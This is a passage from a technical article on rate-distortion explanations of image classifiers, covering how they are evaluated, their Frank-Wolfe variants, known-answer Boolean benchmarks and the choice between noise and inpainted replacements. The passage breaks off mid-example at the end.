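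The test derives from pixel-flipping, which Wojciech Samek and colleagues developed in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They worked in the opposite direction, starting from the real picture and destroying the highest-scored regions first. With a good heatmap, the classifier's score should fall quickly, and they measured this by the area over the score's curve. By this measure, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored better than sensitivity maps and deconvolution, an older way of projecting a network's activity back onto the picture.

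Restoring and destroying inputs can favour opposite orders when the evidence is redundant. In (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4), again with every input equal to 1, restoring x1 and x3 guarantees the prediction, while restoring x1 and x2 preserves it with probability only 3/4. The restoring test therefore favours starting with x1 and x3. If we start from the full input and randomise x1 and x3 instead, the prediction doesn't change, because x2 and x4 still equal 1. Randomising x1 and x2 lowers the probability to 3/4, so the destroying test favours starting with that pair. Macdonald and colleagues chose the direction that matches their definition of relevance.

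### Digits and dogs

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images with 784 pixels each. Macdonald and colleagues trained a small network on them. It had three convolutional layers, each followed by average pooling, and two fully connected layers, and it classified 99% of the test images correctly. The photographs came from STL-10, which has ten classes such as dogs, birds and trucks. For these they used VGG-16, a much larger network already trained on the ImageNet collection. They retrained it in three stages of 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and reached 93.5% accuracy. Before the last stage they replaced its max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small region, with average pooling, which RDE's propagation rules cover. The photographs experiment therefore explains a modified VGG-16.

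The reference distribution was a Gaussian estimated from the training images, with a rank-30 covariance matrix for the low-rank version of RDE. The penalty weight λ was 0.5 for digits and 0.05 for photographs.

The seven competitors were LRP, Deep Taylor decomposition, Sensitivity Analysis, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop, SHAP and LIME. Deep Taylor decomposition is related to LRP and also passes the class score back through the layers. SmoothGrad averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, Guided Backprop discards negative signals when computing slopes, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. All the maps explained the raw score of the predicted class, before the softmax step that turns raw scores into probabilities.

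For a handwritten six, both versions of RDE highlighted an area near the top of the digit, which distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. That is sensible, since closing the gap there would change the digit. The two versions differed more for a photograph of a dog, where the low-rank one picked out finer details, such as those in its face. Agreement with human intuition is weak evidence, so the curves matter more.

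Macdonald and colleagues ran the ordering test on 50 test images per dataset, five from each class, with 512 random inputs per digit and 64 per photograph. On MNIST, RDE's distortion fell fastest. On STL-10 it also fell fastest at low rates, but other methods reached lower distortions once more pixels had been restored. Macdonald and colleagues say this is to be expected, because RDE produces sparse maps and is not designed for high rates. Many pixels in a sparse map score zero, and the test restores these tied pixels in random order after those with positive scores. Methods that give every pixel a different score still determine the order at that stage.

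### How much weight the curves can bear

Fifty images is a small sample. The random inputs are less of a problem, since 64 draws for each of the 50 photographs make 3,200 runs at every point on the curve. But the standard error from the choice of images is about 14% of the standard deviation between images, however many random inputs one draws. An error of that size might account for a small gap between two curves, but not a large one.

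Macdonald and colleagues tuned RDE's parameters by grid search on a single image per dataset. Tuning on one image is very unlikely to have fitted the settings to the whole test set, but it is also a poor way to find the right λ. They describe no similar tuning for the other seven methods, though some of these also have settings that matter. LIME's maps, for example, depend on how it divides the image into regions.

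In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Münster, *Rate-Distortion System zur Erklärung von Entscheidungen von neuronalen Netzwerken*, Segeroth (2023) tried to replicate the RDE results but could not fully reproduce them and found no clear superiority for RDE. The original trained networks were not available online, so Segeroth trained new ones. The photograph experiment is weak evidence because its network reached only 73% test accuracy against 99% on its training data, the images were 96 by 96 pixels rather than the 224 by 224 used in the published code, and the smallest λ tried was 0.1, twice the original value.

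The digit experiment is harder to dismiss. The network had the same design and 99% accuracy as the original, and the values tried for λ included the original 0.5. However, the scores started at 0.25, as in the published code, rather than at 0.2, as stated in the paper. Segeroth reports a clearly higher distortion than in the original. This alone is weak evidence, because distortion in raw scores depends on the network's scale. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases quadruples the distortion without changing any predicted class. It is stronger evidence that the method no longer outperformed the others, since all of them were applied to the same network. The 2019 ranking may depend on the particular network, though I would not call this a refutation.

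Segeroth also applied RDE to a network that chose one of 30 protocols for a chest CT scan, based on the referring department and the doctor's written question. RDE marked words such as "Lungenarterienembolie" (pulmonary embolism) as relevant. For one protocol, it also marked the absence of "Tumor" and "Husten" (cough) as relevant. This fits the definition, because holding a word's variable at zero stops the random replacement from inserting that word. RDE again had no clear advantage in the ordering test.

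### Scoring a method on its own objective

RDE searches for scores that give low distortion at a low rate, and the ordering test measures distortion at each rate. Both use random replacements, and the test can approximate R(ε) only if it draws them from the same reference distribution as RDE. None of the seven competing methods tries to minimise this distortion, so RDE is likely to do well on the test.

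A map can divide credit correctly and still lose, because the test measures distortion. In (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4), all four variables have the same Shapley value by symmetry, so an exact Shapley map ranks them as a four-way tie. After two random restorations its average distortion is 1/24, while the best order reaches 0.

The authors justify the test by their explicit definition of relevance. Jan Macdonald's doctoral thesis, *The Reliability of Deep Learning for Signal and Image Processing*, argues that earlier heuristics relied on their own notions of interpretability, often unstated, which made their results difficult to compare. An explicit definition allows a quantitative comparison. If "relevant" means "enough to preserve the score", then the right test measures how well the score survives, and a method should not be marked down for aiming to do well on it.

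Researchers on language models have had a similar argument. Their sufficiency metric measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when only the words selected by an explanation are kept. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages this over explanations that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and treats finding an explanation as a search for the best average. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that such a search is always possible in principle, because these metrics depend only on the input, the explanation and the classifier's outputs. One could conclude either that the metrics are worthless or that everyone should optimise them directly.

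The reply holds up to a point for RDE, because RDE does not directly minimise the quantity that the test measures. It minimises an estimate computed by passing Gaussians through the layers, and it blends pixels with noise instead of keeping or replacing them. The test does keep or replace each pixel, and it runs the actual network on the result. If the Gaussian estimate were badly wrong, or the descent got stuck, RDE's curve would show it. The 2019 curves are therefore decent evidence that the heuristic finds low-distortion sets in those two networks, but the test cannot show that low distortion is the right meaning of relevance.

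A good score also depends on how the classifier behaves on inputs it never meets in use. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how to exploit this. It alters the classifier's confidence on inputs with words removed, which raises the sufficiency score while the predictions and explanations for ordinary inputs stay the same. This cannot favour one method over another when all of them explain the same untampered network, as they did in 2019, but it is a reason not to compare scores across networks. (Whether random inputs are a fair probe of an image classifier in the first place is a separate dispute.)

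### Functions with a known answer

On pictures, the ordering test can only show which of the tested methods found the best sets, and all of them might be far from the minimum. For a small logical function, the minimum is known. Macdonald used this in the 2020 workshop paper, writing a Boolean function with known prime implicants (sufficient reasons from which no variable can be removed) as a neural network and investigating which relevance methods highlight those implicants.

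The prime implicants also show which variables should get no relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that a variable which appears in none of them is irrelevant to the prediction. One example is the earlier function that detects three zeros in a row, with the input 01000010. The first bit is a zero, but the 1 next to it keeps it out of any run, so it is in no prime implicant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless positive. Fixing only the first bit leaves the second random, so it might be a zero, and the probability of keeping the output rises from 107/256 to 120/256. A map that highlights the first bit therefore fails the known-answer test, although nobody would have noticed the same error on a photograph.

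Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) ran a larger test of this kind in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*. They generated ten random formulas for each size from three to ten variables and trained a ReLU network on each until it made no errors. Every network had 12 inputs, so at least two of them never mattered. They then used the methods to explain the output for every possible input.

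The known answer here is the degree of responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation, rather than a prime implicant. A variable scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables you must change before the output depends on this one. On the three-input circuit at (1, 1, 1), changing x1 or x2 alone flips the output, so both score 1. No change to the other inputs makes x3 = 1 necessary for the output, so x3 scores 0.

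The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the maps and the true responsibilities for ten-variable formulas, where zero is a perfect match. B-ReX, the team's own method, changes blocks of variables and splits the blocks that matter into smaller ones.

| Method | Formulas with AND and OR only | NOT and XOR also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
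| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency (slopes) | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

B-ReX ranks first, but it was designed to approximate responsibility, so the circularity objection applies here too. It trailed plain slopes and DeepLift on an AND of two XORs, where the team counted how often each method's top variables exactly matched the relevant ones, using an older definition of relevance. The match rate was 77% for plain slopes, 73% for DeepLift and 64% for B-ReX. RDE was not in the comparison.

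Shapley values do poorly partly because they define relevance differently from responsibility. On the three-input circuit, the absolute values of the exact Shapley values, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, while the scaled responsibilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The divergence between them is 0.10, although both are exact. Definitions also differ on a simpler case, an OR of two true inputs. In an earlier benchmark by Tritscher and colleagues, neither input is relevant, because changing one alone has no effect. Responsibility gives each of them ½, and a smallest sufficient reason contains only one of them. The known answer depends on the definition chosen, so these tests can show that a method fails at its own task, but not which definition is right.

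Pictures can also have known answers, though looser ones. *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes CLEVR-XAI, a 2022 benchmark in which a network answers questions about objects in an image and a good map should highlight those objects. LRP was one of the best of eleven methods. Samek co-developed both LRP and the benchmark. The objects show what the network should use, so if it gets the answer from some other clue, an accurate map would look wrong.

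Boolean formulas avoid this problem only at the corners, where every input is 0 or 1. A trained network can match the whole truth table and still do anything between the corners, where its behavior affects both slopes and RDE's blended inputs. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) offers better test networks. Its method learns a Boolean circuit from examples and compiles it exactly into a ReLU network, with a certificate that matches each gate to its own part of the network. A benchmark built on such networks could check a map against both the truth table and the gates that produced the output.

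## Fixing the number of relevant variables in advance: the Frank-Wolfe version

In the original version of RDE, the user sets λ, the penalty per variable, and learns only after the descent how many variables the map contains. On the three-input circuit, λ = 0.05 gave scores that sum to 1.54, and λ = 0.03 gave scores that sum to 1.70. The right λ also depends on the scale of the network's scores. Someone who wants a map of 50 pixels has to repeat the descent with different values of λ, and some rates may be unattainable with any λ. For example, when we allowed only whole sets on the circuit, no λ selected the best single variable.

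In *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, Macdonald and colleagues replaced the price with a limit on the rate:

minimise D(s) subject to ‖s‖₁ ≤ k, with every s_i between 0 and 1.

The user now chooses k, the number of relevant variables, directly. This new problem is called rate-constrained RDE. The method still estimates D(s) by passing Gaussians through the network, and it solves the problem with an algorithm that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956.

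### The algorithm on five variables

1. Start from any allowed scores, such as all zeros.
2. Compute the slope of the distortion with respect to each score.
3. Build a target v that gives 1 to the k variables with the most negative slopes and 0 to all others. If fewer than k slopes are negative, only those variables get a 1.
4. Replace s with (1 − η)s + ηv, where the step size η lies between 0 and 1.
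5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the scores settle.

Step 3 is called the linear step because it finds the allowed v that minimises the linear function Σ g_i v_i, where g_i is the slope for variable i. Each unit of score placed on variable i changes this sum by g_i, so the sum is smallest when the variables with the most negative slopes, up to k of them, get full scores. The target therefore always gives each variable either a full score or zero, even though fractional scores are allowed.

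Suppose there are five variables, k = 2, and every score is currently 0.4. The table compares a Frank-Wolfe step (η = 0.25) with a projected gradient descent step, which subtracts the slopes from the scores and then moves to the nearest allowed point.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current scores | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Slopes | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | |
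| Frank-Wolfe target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Scores after the Frank-Wolfe step | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Scores minus slopes | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| The same after projection | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 2.0 |

The target contains x1 and x4. It leaves out x3, whose slope is also negative, because it can contain at most two variables. If only x1 had a negative slope, the target would contain x1 alone.

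The Frank-Wolfe step needs no projection, because a weighted average of two allowed points also has scores between 0 and 1 that sum to at most k. The gradient step exceeds the limit on the sum by 0.6, so the projection subtracts 0.12 from every score. In general, the projection must also clip scores at 0 and 1, which requires a search for the right amount to subtract. That search takes little computation, so avoiding it is only a small advantage here.

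Frank-Wolfe also tends to produce sparse scores, and *Improved algorithms and novel applications of the FrankWolfe.jl library* (2025) gives this as a reason for using it in RDE. If all scores start at zero, at most tk variables can have nonzero scores after t steps. This bound is weak for photographs, since 50 steps with k = 2,000 could reach 100,000 of the 150,528 inputs. The scores stay sparse only if the algorithm keeps selecting mostly the same inputs.

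### What the algorithm guarantees

The linear step also gives the Frank-Wolfe gap, which measures how much room for improvement remains. The gap is the largest value of Σ −g_i(v_i − s_i) over all allowed v, and the target v attains it. In the example above, the gap is 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56. If the gap is zero, s is a stationary point, where no small allowed move lowers the distortion to first order.

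For a convex objective, which has no local minima other than global ones, the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. RDE's objective is not convex in general. Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, proved that the smallest gap seen in t steps is then at most

max{2h₀, C}/√(t + 1),

where h₀ is how far the starting value lies above the global minimum, and C bounds the curvature of the objective. Halving this bound takes about four times as many steps. The theorem covers two rules for choosing the step size, and it needs slopes that change smoothly. The Gaussian estimate satisfies this as long as every neuron's input keeps some variance, but it can have kinks where the variance reaches zero.

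A small gap does not mean that the set is good. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the gap is a local property, generally unrelated to the distance to the global minimum. For example, a network might compute ϱ(x1 + x2 − 1), with both inputs equal to 1, k = 2, and a replacement value that is always 0. If both scores start at 0, a small increase in either leaves the output at 0, so all slopes and the gap are zero. The algorithm then stops at a distortion of ½, although fixing both variables would reduce it to 0. Random replacements make such flat regions less likely, because some random values bring the neuron close to switching on. But they can't rule out bad stationary points, and the hardness theorem applies to this method too.

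### When the best scores are not a set

The rate constraint limits the sum of the scores, so it can still spread one variable's worth of score over several variables. The three-input circuit at (1, 1, 1) shows this, and it is small enough to use the exact distortion in place of the Gaussian estimate. With s3 = 0 and s1 + s2 ≤ 1, the distortion is

D(s) = ((1 − s1)² + (1 − s2)² + 1)/16.

At zero, the slopes are −1/8 for x1 and x2 and 0 for x3, so with k = 2 the first target is {x1, x2}. A common rule sets the step size to 2/(t + 2), with t counted from 0, so the first step goes all the way to the target and reaches distortion 0. Setting k = 3 gives the same answer, because x3 never has a negative slope at these points.

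With k = 1, x1 and x2 tie. If the algorithm takes x1 first, it moves to (1, 0, 0), where the distortion is 1/8. Now x2 has the most negative slope, and a step of size 2/3 gives (1/3, 2/3, 0). The algorithm then steps toward x1 again and keeps alternating between the two as the scores approach (½, ½, 0). The distortion there is 3/32, or about 0.094, lower than the 0.125 of the best single variable. The algorithm has found the minimum, but scores of ½ for both x1 and x2 don't select a set of variables. Rounding gives either x1 or x2, which are equally good here.

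Roux, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe*, studied this rounding problem when choosing which weights of a language model to keep. They used the same constraint and linear step to minimise the squared change in each layer's output. That objective is convex, so they could prove a bound on the error of the rounded solution. One term of the bound shrinks with more iterations, but the term for rounding does not. When they removed 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the fractional solution improved steadily after a short initial drop, while the rounded one got worse at first and never fully caught up. The bound does not apply to RDE, because RDE's objective is not convex.

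Roux and colleagues also found that a better optimiser need not give a better final result. Frank-Wolfe lowered the error within each layer by up to 80% compared with Wanda, a simple scoring rule. But when Frank-Wolfe selected from all the weights, the pruned model predicted text worse than with the simple rules. They had to keep many of the weights that Wanda scored highest and use Frank-Wolfe to select only from the rest. LLaMA-3.1-8B then had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.0, compared with 21.5 with Wanda. RDE could have the same problem, because it also minimises a stand-in for the quantity of interest.

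### Averaging over rates

A map made for k = 50 is little help in choosing which 200 pixels to keep. In the earlier function (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND at least two of x4 to x7), the best single variable was x3, but the best pair was {x1, x2}.

Multi-rate RDE solves the constrained problem for several values of k and averages the resulting maps. Pixels selected even when k is small usually get a higher average than pixels selected only at k = 200. The average therefore ranks more pixels than a single sparse map.

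Averaging can also lose information. If we average the best sets of sizes one and two for the seven-variable function, x1, x2 and x3 all get ½. Breaking this tie at random gives an expected distortion of 0.148 after one variable and 0.052 after two, a total of 0.201. Starting with x1 and x2 gives 0.164 and then 0. Starting with x3, x4 and x5 gives 0.117, then 0.047, then 0, which also adds up to 0.164. Both orders therefore have a lower total distortion than the averaged map.

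### Optimising the order itself

The ordering version of RDE searches for an order with a low average distortion over all rates:

minimise (1/(d − 1)) Σ D(Πp_k), summed over k = 1, …, d − 1.

Here p_k is a list of k ones followed by d − k zeros. The permutation matrix Π has a single 1 in each row and column and assigns each variable a position in the order. Multiplying p_k by Π gives a score of 1 to the variables in the first k positions and 0 to the others. The objective is the average height of the curve in the relevance-ordering test, except that it uses the Gaussian estimate.

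There are d! possible orders, so the method relaxes this problem too. It allows doubly stochastic matrices, whose entries are nonnegative and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. A variable can then be 70% in first place and 30% in second. Its score at rate k is the sum of the first k entries in its row. The scores at rate k sum to k, and no variable's score falls as k grows.

The linear step now assigns each variable to exactly one position so as to minimize the linear objective. The Hungarian method solves this assignment problem exactly in O(d³) operations. Avoiding projection matters more here because projecting onto the doubly stochastic matrices is much more complicated than subtracting a constant from a list of scores.

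The objective for a digit has 783 terms, and each needs its own pass through the network. Stochastic Frank-Wolfe reduces the number of passes by estimating the slopes from a random sample of terms at each step. Besançon, Pokutta and their collaborators added a general interface for such algorithms to their library FrankWolfe.jl to support this research. The interface lets users choose the sample size and average the slopes over recent steps to reduce noise.

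This works for digits but not for photographs. With 784 pixels, d³ is about 480 million operations, which take about half a second at a billion operations per second. With a photograph's 150,528 inputs, the matrix is as large as the full covariance matrix, about 90 gigabytes, and a single linear step could need about 3.4 × 10^15 operations, or 39 days at the same speed. Macdonald and colleagues therefore ran the ordering version only on MNIST and treated multi-rate RDE as an approximation to it.

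### Results on the 2019 networks

Macdonald and colleagues reused the networks and images from the 2019 experiments. Their example maps use limits of 50 to 200 pixels for digits and 2,000 to 8,000 input values for photographs, or about 1% to 5% of a photograph's inputs. They capped runs at 2,000 iterations but report that runs converged after about 50 and finished within seconds. Multi-rate RDE needs one run for each value of k.

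In the relevance-ordering test, each single-rate map did best near the rate it was made for. The multi-rate map's curve roughly followed the lowest single-rate curve at every rate, so averaging worsened the results less on real images than in the seven-variable example. On MNIST, the ordering version did best overall. The FrankWolfe.jl paper describes this version as close to the single-rate solutions at their own rates and much better than an order obtained by averaging over all rates.

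On STL-10, multi-rate RDE had lower distortion than the original RDE at every rate. This fixes the weakness seen at high rates in 2019, probably because averaging several maps leaves fewer pixels tied at zero.

Macdonald and colleagues also solved the constrained problem with projected gradient descent. On STL-10, the Frank-Wolfe version had lower distortion than projected gradient descent until about 40% of the input was restored. Since both algorithms minimise the same objective under the same constraint, this difference must come from the optimiser. Most of the improvement over the original RDE could come from using several rates, which projected gradient descent can also do.

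The test favours the ordering version even more than it favoured the original, because the ordering version minimises an estimate of the curve plotted in the test. The results are still good evidence that the new versions find better sets for these networks.

### Later uses and related methods

Wäldchen and colleagues used the Frank-Wolfe solver to train and test classifiers that decide from a few selected pixels. One selector picks at most k pixels to help the classifier, and another picks at most k pixels to mislead it. On MNIST, they compared selectors that run Frank-Wolfe on every image with U-Nets, networks trained to predict the selection in one pass. When a U-Net was the helper and Frank-Wolfe the opponent, the opponent had an advantage because it could optimise directly on each test image, while the helper relied on what it had learned from the training set.

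Other recent methods also limit the total score. *SSplain* (2025) explains classifications of retinal images from premature babies. It limits either the number of nonzero pixels or the sum of their scores, allows only pixels on blood vessels, and encourages smooth maps. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) rescales the map during optimisation to keep its average score equal to a budget, so raising one pixel's score lowers the others. But the method also adjusts the budget and penalises large ones, so the user again has to choose a penalty weight.

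Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) introduced Ra-NEM, the closest recent relative of the ordering version, in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026). They write that, to their knowledge, no earlier method directly optimised the curves obtained by restoring or removing pixels. But the ordering version of RDE did this for the restoring curve in 2021, using distortion instead of the class probability.

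Ra-NEM avoids the huge matrix by storing one score per pixel and sorting the scores. A U-Net learns to predict these scores from 10,000 training images of 224 by 224 pixels. For each image, the training procedure draws six values of k, adds random noise to the scores, keeps the top k pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or noise. It then trains the U-Net to raise the probability of the original class. Sorting has no useful gradient, so the procedure computes gradients as if a smooth function had selected the pixels, but the classifier still receives images in which each pixel is either kept or fully replaced.

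Møller and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers. Their score is the area under the restoring curve minus the area under the removal curve, so a higher score is better.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

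RISE, which averages the results of many randomly masked copies, took an average of 12.8 seconds per picture. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds, after 12 to 16 minutes of training for each classifier. Ra-NEM came only fifth on VGG16, a modified form of which RDE used for photographs. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes fails because it predicts a ranking without optimising it for each picture. RDE does optimise for each picture, but their comparison included no version of it.

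## What should replace the withheld inputs: Gaussian noise or realistic completions

Every version of RDE described so far fills the withheld positions with Gaussian noise. For photographs, the Frank-Wolfe maps keep only about 1% to 5% of the input values, so the network receives an input that is almost all noise and unlike any picture in its training data. Its score may depend mostly on how it reacts to noise, and reveal little about why it labelled the original photograph "dog".

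Noise can lead to overestimating or underestimating how many pixels a prediction depends on. If noise disrupts the network in general, the score recovers only after more pixels are restored than the prediction needs, often many more. If the network tends to label noise as "jigsaw puzzle", a few pixels will seem enough to explain a "jigsaw puzzle" prediction.

### Evidence that the replacement itself changes the prediction

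In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deleted, blurred or averaged out randomly chosen pixels. They show examples in which two image classifiers changed their predictions although most of the picture was still visible. Since the pixels were chosen at random, the unnatural replacements probably caused these changes, rather than the loss of anything important.

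*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, and measured how far the altered images lie from the training data, using distances in the network's internal representation. When the test started from a fully replaced image and restored the pixels in order of relevance, about 80% of the total score came from images far from the training data. About 80% came from images close to the training data when the test instead started from the real image and replaced its pixels.

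This objection matters for the 2019 comparison because the relevance-ordering test restores pixels to a random input. Picard and colleagues studied other networks and measured the class score, so their 80% figure may not carry over. But RDE's lead on photographs was at low rates, where the input is almost entirely noise and the objection is strongest.

### Filling the gaps with a trained network

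Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, replace the noise with the output of an inpainting network G. It receives the kept values, the mask s and some random numbers n, and produces values for the gaps. During training, a second network learns to tell completed inputs from real ones, and G learns to produce completions that this second network cannot detect. The obfuscated input is

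z = s ⊙ x + (1 − s) ⊙ G(x, s, n),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each new n gives a different completion. If the training succeeds, z is a random real-looking input that agrees with x on the kept variables, so this is conditional replacement. The objective is still distortion plus a penalty on the rate.

Heiß and colleagues describe three ways to find the mask. One is continuous relaxation, the 2019 approach, which allows scores between 0 and 1 and optimizes them by gradient descent. They report that the scores ended up at 0 or 1 in practice.

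Another way is to give each variable a probability θ_i of being kept, draw random masks and adjust the probabilities. Sampling binary masks gives no useful gradient for this adjustment, so the method samples from the concrete distribution, a smooth substitute whose values almost always lie near 0 or 1 at low temperature. The inpainter then receives nearly the same kind of mask as in training, and the classifier receives hardly any blended values.

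Matching pursuit starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the distortion most. Choosing 5 variables out of 100 takes 490 distortion estimates, so the method suits inputs with few parts. It also never removes a variable, so in the earlier seven-variable function it would take x3 first and miss the perfect pair {x1, x2}.

### Musical notes and radio maps

In the audio experiment, Heiß and colleagues explained a network that recognises acoustic instruments from single notes in the NSynth library. They split each note into frequencies between 20 and 8,000 hertz. Each frequency has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts), and the mask can drop either. They trained the inpainter for 200 epochs and judged its output satisfactory, although it had not fully converged. The search used the concrete distribution and a million descent steps.

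For one guitar note, the mask kept 30 to 60 hertz, where only guitars in the dataset have a particular slope. For a bass note, it kept 100 to 230 hertz. It also kept many frequencies with almost no magnitude, which suggests that the network uses the absence of a frequency as evidence. Segeroth's CT-scan classifier used missing words in the same way.

In a further test, Heiß and colleagues used a mask with only two entries, one for the whole magnitude spectrum and one for all the phases, and optimised it over all notes of a class at once.

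| What the mask keeps | Instruments | Magnitude score | Phase score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | brass, bass, vocal, organ | from 0.829 (organ) to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phase only | keyboard, guitar, reed, flute | from 0.0 (guitar) to 0.136 (reed) | 0.999 or 1.0 |
| Magnitude only | strings | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Neither | mallet | 0.005 | 0.217 |

The method keeps phase for eight of the ten classes, with strings the clear exception. For mallets, it turns on neither switch, because the distortion is small compared with the penalty even when the inpainter generates the whole note.

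In the radio experiment, Heiß and colleagues explain a network that estimates signal strength across a city. Its inputs are the transmitter's location, a map with a few buildings missing, and some signal measurements. The data cover 700 maps with 80 transmitters each. In one case, the network correctly predicted a radio shadow behind a building missing from its map. They wanted to know whether it had inferred the building from the measurements or from the pattern of the other buildings. They ran matching pursuit over whole buildings and single measurements, and counted distortion only in a small patch around the shadow.

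In one experiment, a second network filled in the withheld measurements using only the transmitter and the buildings kept so far. With few buildings to block the signal, its estimates were too bright, so the search had to find measurements that darken the patch. It chose ones inside the missing building's shadow. When only 2.5% of the withheld measurements were filled in and the rest left out, the search also chose bright measurements just in front of the building, which apparently kept the network from drawing the building too large. The prediction was the same both times, so the difference between the explanations came entirely from the replacement.

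Neither experiment compares inpainting with noise. They show that inpainting works on unusual kinds of data, but not that it identifies the inputs that determine the network's classification more accurately than noise does.

### Estimating the distortion by sampling

In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general version of RDE. At each descent step, they draw several random replacements, run the model on each obfuscated input, and average the changes in the output. They then compute the gradients by automatic differentiation. This works for any differentiable model, including those that output a whole map, and for any measure of change in the output.

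The sampling version does not use assumed density filtering (ADF), which needs rules for every type of layer and a Gaussian input. An inpainter's completions are not Gaussian, and their distribution changes with the mask. Sampling also avoids modifying the classifier, which was necessary for VGG-16 in 2019. The sampling estimate has no systematic error and gets arbitrarily close to the true distortion with enough samples, while running ADF longer does not remove its error.

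Sampling adds random error and computing time. Kolek and colleagues use 64 samples per step for photographs, so the standard error of each distortion estimate is an eighth of the standard deviation across single runs. Drawing new samples at every step lets some of this error average out over the 2,000 steps. But 64 runs take about twice as many multiplications as a pass of low-rank ADF with 30 columns, and 32 times as many as a pass of diagonal ADF. 64 samples will also usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand completions, so a claim with δ close to 1 needs a separate check.

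Sampling is feasible but slow for photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. With 16 samples per step, the pixel version took 34 seconds per photograph on one graphics card, while Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path, took 0.48 seconds.

Kolek and colleagues also added a term to the radio network's training. The term penalises any change in the estimate at a missing building when all the other buildings are removed from the map, which pushes the network to rely on measurements. They show one example of the effect.

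### CartoonX: selecting wavelet coefficients

*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, applies the mask to an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels, a method called CartoonX. Each coefficient describes brightness changes at one position and one scale. A few coarse coefficients can describe a large smooth area, while a sharp edge needs many fine ones. Because CartoonX penalizes every coefficient it keeps, blurry regions add little to the penalty and detail adds a lot, so the method keeps detail only if the classifier's score depends on it.

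The procedure follows general RDE:

1. Transform the image into wavelet coefficients at five scales and give each coefficient a score of 1.
2. Blend each coefficient with Gaussian noise according to its score. The noise has the mean and standard deviation of the image's own coefficients at that scale.
3. Transform back to pixels, clip the values to the allowed range and run the classifier.
4. Average the distortion over the noise samples, add the penalty, and take a descent step.
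5. After 2,000 steps, multiply the greyscale image's coefficients by the scores and transform back.

The result is a simplified picture, not a heatmap, so a black area in it can still be relevant if it was black in the original.

Kolek and colleagues compared CartoonX with eight other methods, including the pixel version of RDE, on 100 random ImageNet photographs. They kept the highest-scored coefficients or pixels and randomised the rest. CartoonX's distortion fell fastest at low rates. It also reached lower distortion with sparser masks than the pixel version at every λ they tried. They report that keeping random wavelet coefficients is not inherently better than keeping random pixels, which suggests that the gain does not come simply from wavelet coefficients being a more efficient unit.

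Kolek and colleagues see CartoonX as mainly useful for explaining mistakes. When a classifier labelled a picture of a man holding a dog as "diaper", the CartoonX picture looked like a man holding a baby. For a striped sweater labelled "screw", CartoonX kept the stripes, which resemble a screw's thread. These readings are plausible, but they depend on human intuition about blurry pictures, and Kolek and colleagues also show cases where the result makes no sense to a viewer.

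Replacing the noise with zeros made the relevance maps much less meaningful, while four different measures of distortion in the output gave similar results. So the reference distribution mattered more than the distortion measure.

CartoonX replaces the withheld inputs with samples from a simple, well-understood distribution instead of using an inpainter, although three of its five authors had worked on the 2020 inpainting paper. They accepted that this distribution represents real images poorly because an inpainter can make the mask misleading. If an inpainter always adds a car next to a traffic light, the mask can leave out the car even though the classifier needs it. A reader then cannot tell whether the car was unimportant or the inpainter filled it in.

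### When a completion restores the evidence

Two inputs are enough to show the problem. Let x1 and x2 always be equal, both 0 or both 1 with probability ½ each, and let the classifier be Φ(x1, x2) = x1. It never reads x2. At the input (1, 1), the prediction survives with these probabilities:

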